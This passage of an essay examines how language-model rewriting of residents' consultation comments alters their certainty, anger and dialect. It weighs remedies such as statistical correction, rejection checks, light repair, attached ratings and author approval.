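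Van Nuenen's request to keep the author's voice and emotional tone had a similarly partial effect on personal stories. It reduced the average size of the stylistic changes by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76, but most features still moved in the same direction. The change in emotional words shrank the most, by roughly 55%. The loss of first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only 10–15%, and words that give reasons, such as "because", still disappeared. Van Nuenen suggests that such a prompt is better at stopping a model from adding things than from removing them. In the bus paraphrase, it might prevent the addition of "profoundly disheartened" but not the removal of "us" or the ten years of promises.

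The choice of model made more difference than the instruction. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less when van Nuenen asked it only to improve them (0.60) than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did when he asked them to preserve the voice (0.93 and 0.97). Neither experiment asked for politeness. Polite wording partly conflicts with keeping all of a resident's anger, so an organiser who asks for both can't assume that the model will keep the anger.

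### Balanced errors are still errors

Suppose a model makes 20 of 100 comments one point more certain and another 20 one point less certain. The average certainty stays the same, but the model has misrepresented 40 residents. That is acceptable for an organiser who wants only the average, but not for an official deciding whether to redraw the map because of one comment about the dialysis clinic.

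Even the average may be unbiased only for the consultation as a whole. If the 20 comments that became firmer are all guesses about the clinic and the 20 that became softer are all eyewitness reports about the driver, the council will be too confident about one problem and too doubtful about the other. Balancing the errors removes the average bias, but the model has to make fewer errors to keep each comment faithful.

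### Correcting the scores afterwards

Wang, Eshghi, Ding and Gopal, who found that rephrasing made tweets more neutral, also proposed a statistical correction. According to ScienceBlog, they trained models to predict a tweet's original sentiment from its rephrased version, and the predictions recovered the original tone. ScienceBlog doesn't report how large the remaining errors were.

A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose readers rate the force of comments from 1 to 5, and a rewrite moves every comment halfway towards 3. If x is the original's force and y is the rewrite's, then

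y = 3 + 0.5(x − 3)

and the organiser can recover the original value by reversing the formula:

x = 3 + (y − 3) / 0.5

A rewrite rated 4 came from a comment rated 5, and a rewrite rated 2 came from a comment rated 1. The original ratings can be recovered exactly because the shrinkage toward the middle of the scale is known and is the same for every comment.

Dividing by 0.5 also doubles any error in the ratings, so if a reader's rating is off by half a point, the corrected score is off by a full point. If only a tenth of the original differences remained, the same half-point error would become five points, which is larger than the scale's whole range.

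The shrinkage may also differ between supporters and opponents, since Eshghi told DIGIT that negative tweets lost more of their force than positive ones. Suppose a rewrite halves negative scores but keeps 80% of positive ones, so that −3 becomes −1.5 and +3 becomes +2.4. An organiser who divides both by the average factor, 0.65, gets −2.3 and +3.7, so opponents still look too mild and supporters now look keener than they are. Separate factors would fix this, but the organiser would have to estimate them from comments like the ones being corrected, and repeat the estimates for each dialect and after each change of model.

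No formula can recover the difference between two comments once rewriting has turned them into the same sentence. Suppose rewriting turns both a furious resident's comment (intensity 5) and a mildly annoyed resident's comment (intensity 2) into "I am dissatisfied with the delays." A formula that uses only the rewritten sentence must give both the same score. If the two kinds of comment are equally common, the best estimate is 3.5, which is wrong by 1.5 points each time.

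A formula might still get the total right. If furious residents wrote 10 of every 100 such sentences, an average score of 2.3 would give the correct total of 230, though nobody could tell which ten they wrote. But the formula would fail when the amount of anger was unusual. If the next consultation is about a broken promise and furious residents wrote 30 of the 100, the true total is 290 and the formula still gives 230.

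Correction makes most sense when the originals no longer exist, for example when people rephrase their own posts with a model before researchers collect them. Councils will also face this problem because some residents use a model to write their comments. A council that did the rewriting itself should still have the originals and can score those instead.

### Rejecting bad rewrites and training better models

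Belem and colleagues propose, but did not test, comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting it if the certainty has changed. If every attempt independently had a 40% chance of changing the certainty, about 6 of 100 comments would have no faithful version after three attempts (0.4³ = 0.064). But some comments are probably harder to rewrite faithfully than others. If a model distorts 30 of the 100 every time and each of the others one time in seven, the first round still produces 40 distorted rewrites, but about 30 comments have no faithful version after three rounds.

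Repeated attempts also give the checker more chances to make a mistake. In the tests with planted changes, an early version of the certainty judge missed 9 of 100 increases. If a model firms up a comment every time and the judge's misses are independent, the chance that it lets through at least one of five bad rewrites is

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38

It is safer to stop after two or three attempts and use the original comment. Each attempt also takes three model requests, one to rewrite the comment and two to judge it with the texts in both orders. The checker must judge dialect reliably, or it may reject a correct translation of "The 14 be late" for adding "usually".

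Training could improve a model's first rewrite. Belem and colleagues suggest training on rewrites that preserve certainty, or penalising the model for changing it. These are also proposals. There is some evidence that training helps with emotion. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further on selected examples, and ScienceBlog describes its output as closer to the sentiment patterns of human writing. But a model can match the overall pattern while making an angry resident sound calm and a calm one sound angry. To show that fine-tuning works for consultations, researchers would have to report how closely each rewrite matched its own original.

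### Using the rewrite for sorting only

An organiser can also let software group the rewrites while officials read the originals. Xin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the grouping part of this approach in *Identifying Public Response Topics to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention’s COVID-19 Communications*. They had three language models each rewrite 25,027 replies to tweets from the CDC, the US public health agency, in two ways. The light version corrected grammar, typing errors and fragments, while the formal version used the professional English of a public health report.

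Four topic models, programs that look for recurring subjects in a collection of texts, then processed the originals and both versions. The models output each subject as a list of keywords, and a coherence score measures how strongly those words are associated in a reference collection. The table gives the scores when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the rewriting.

| Topic model | Originals | Light repair | Formal rewrite |
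|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| BERTopic | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| TSCTM | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| FASTopic | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Formal rewriting helped LDA, the oldest of the four programs, by far the most. LDA depends on the same words recurring, and informal writers spell and phrase things in many ways. The newer programs gained less, and FASTopic did slightly worse with formal text than with the originals. Xin and colleagues note that the reference collection was Wikipedia, so formal wording may have scored better partly because it resembles an encyclopedia. They measured the quality of the keyword lists but did not measure whether each reply was put in the right group.

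Four experts rated the formal rewrites less faithful than the light repairs. They compared 30 of the replies with both versions and scored how well each preserved meaning, stance and tone together. Light repair averaged 4.38 out of 5 and formal rewriting 3.42. The sample was small and the experts could tell which version was which, but the gap is large and the paper's examples make it believable.

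One reply mocked the idea of trusting Pfizer, mentioned the company's $2.3 billion criminal plea deal, and ended "sign me right up *eye roll*". The light rewrite kept the eye roll. The formal rewrite, which began "Concerns exist regarding public trust in Pfizer", removed all the sarcasm and would most mislead a reader, but it helped one program sort the reply by subject. The program matched the formal text to a subject whose keywords included "trust", "responsibility" and "profit", which described the complaint better than the general vaccine words it had produced from the original.

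Xin and colleagues therefore advise analysts to interpret the original and rewritten comments together when sarcasm, anger or uncertainty matters. In a consultation, this means showing officials the original first. The moderation experiment with hateful comments suggested that putting the original behind a link is a weaker safeguard. The main drawbacks of showing originals are longer reading time, exposure to abuse, and less protection for writers whose style might identify them. Officials who can't read everything can read a random sample from each group, rather than a selection of the best-written comments.

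This arrangement suits dialect speakers fairly well. The software works from standard English, which it handles better, and officials can still read the habitual "be" in the original. They may not understand it, so a speaker of the dialect should be available to explain. Comments in other languages need a translation for reading as well as for sorting, and keeping the original beside it lets a bilingual colleague check how angry the writer sounded.

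### Repairing only what blocks understanding

If officials need an edited text, the organiser can fix only the problems that would stop them from understanding it. The experts preferred this kind of light repair, and formal rewriting did little or no better than it with three of the four topic models. Light repair can still change a claim. One person replied to the CDC that people were getting Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, after vaccination. The lightly repaired version added "reports indicate", which attributes the claim to a source that the writer never mentioned.

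A prompt for minimal edits is therefore not enough by itself, as the grammar correction that removed a student's "perhaps" also showed. A simple program could compare the original with the rewrite and flag every hedge, number, negative, swear word or capitalised word that has disappeared. This takes little computing and no judgement about tone, but it would miss an addition such as "reports indicate" unless it also checked for new hedges and sources.

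Explaining dialect in brackets is safer than replacing it. For example, "The 14 be late [is usually late]" keeps the resident's words and helps an official who doesn't know the grammar. If the organiser has access to the model's activations, steering them towards African American English (AAE) might also stop the model from treating the grammar as a mistake.

Correcting the grammar may not be enough when people write in a second language. Suppose a French speaker writes, "Since two years I wait the bus, it is not normal." A careful editor would change this to "I have been waiting for the bus for two years. It is not normal." In French, "ce n'est pas normal" often means that something is unacceptable, but English readers may take "not normal" as a mild remark that the delay is unusual. A light edit keeps this weaker wording, and only the writer or someone who knows French can supply the missing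 force.

### Ratings and labels beside the text

A consultation form can ask residents to rate how much the outcome matters to them and how sure they are, and these ratings can stay with the comment in the groups and the summary. Because the ratings are entered separately, rewriting the comment can't soften them. The bus comment might then reach an official as "A shuttle would help (writer's certainty: 3 out of 10)". The wording is still too firm, but the official can see that the writer was unsure. There is indirect evidence for this design, since readers of IPCC reports interpreted probability phrases more accurately when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase. No experiment here has tested it in a consultation.

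Collecting these ratings adds two questions to the form. One certainty rating can't describe the whole bus comment, because its writer was sure about the broken promises but unsure about the shuttle, so the form should ask which part the writer is least sure of. Reporting only the average importance rating would hide a small group of people who answered ten among a large group who answered three.

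Ratings have a clear advantage for residents who write in a dialect or a second language, because a reader who misses the emphasis in "They BEEN cut that route" will still understand a rating of 9. The questions have to be in a language the resident reads well. Groups may also differ in how readily they use the ends of a scale, so an organiser shouldn't treat a half-point difference between two communities as a difference in need.

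It may be possible to turn the rating back into words. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) did something similar for models' own uncertainty in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence of an answer, rewarding scores that matched how consistently the model gave that answer when asked repeatedly. They then gave a separate editing model a choice of hedges suited to each score. People preferred the resulting answers to those from the strongest earlier method 96% of the time on average, when comparing them on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

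A consultation could use the resident's score instead of the model's, so that the editor would write "might help" for a 3. This extrapolates from Liu and colleagues' work, which did not involve preserving another person's doubt. Readers would again interpret the hedges differently, so the number should stay visible.

When residents haven't rated the tone of their comments, the organiser can label it before rewriting them. Labels are quick to scan, but the evidence for their accuracy is weak, since Policy Lab's prototype showed only invented data and emotion classifiers make many mistakes. A label can also make such a mistake look official. If software marks comments in AAE as hostile more often than other comments, readers will see the biased label before they read the comment. The software might also mistake a second-language writer's unidiomatic phrase for coldness.

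A short quotation makes a better label for a comment than "anger: high". If a resident writes that they are "DONE waiting" after ten years of promises, quoting those two words takes no more space than an emotion category, and an official can see what the resident is tired of. Someone still has to choose the quotation, but readers can easily spot a bad choice if the original comment is shown beside it.

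### Letting the author decide

Writers are the best people to catch a rewrite that reverses their sarcasm or removes their doubt, because they know what they meant. In the gun-control conversations, people accepted about two thirds of the optional rephrasings they saw, so many writers will use such suggestions and many will refuse some. Greater Cambridge's summarisation tool already gives respondents a similar choice.

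Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan (2024), in *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, propose a similar tool for online arguments. They had GPT-4 rewrite about 2,000 Reddit replies to sound more open to the opposing view, using six strategies such as thanking the other person or acknowledging their point. Readers found the rewrites more receptive. A platform could offer such rewrites as suggestions, and Kambhatla and colleagues think people might learn from a suggestion even if they rejected it. They did not test such a tool with writers.

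One of the six strategies added hedges, most often "it might be". Such a hedge can help two strangers keep talking, but in a comment to a council it would turn a resident's eyewitness report into a suspicion. A busy resident might approve the polite new sentence without noticing the change. The approval screen should therefore highlight changes to certainty and force as well as spelling corrections.

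Kambhatla and colleagues also left out replies that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.9 out of 1, because most were too toxic to rewrite without significantly changing their meaning. Consultations could use the same rule and send these comments to a person. That person would need to read them properly, since a classifier that over-flags African American English would otherwise send more of its speakers' comments into a slower queue.

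Asking residents to approve rewrites takes their time and protects some of them less than others. People who write in a second language may miss the difference between "concerned" and "furious" in polished English, and they have good reason to assume that the machine's English is better than theirs. Showing them the rewrite translated back into their own language would help, although the translation could introduce changes of its own. Dialect speakers may notice every change and still accept it because they expect the council to take standard English more seriously. The council can reduce that pressure by making the original the default and telling residents that officials will read it. If a resident closes the page without answering, the original should be submitted, because the resident hasn't approved the rewrite.
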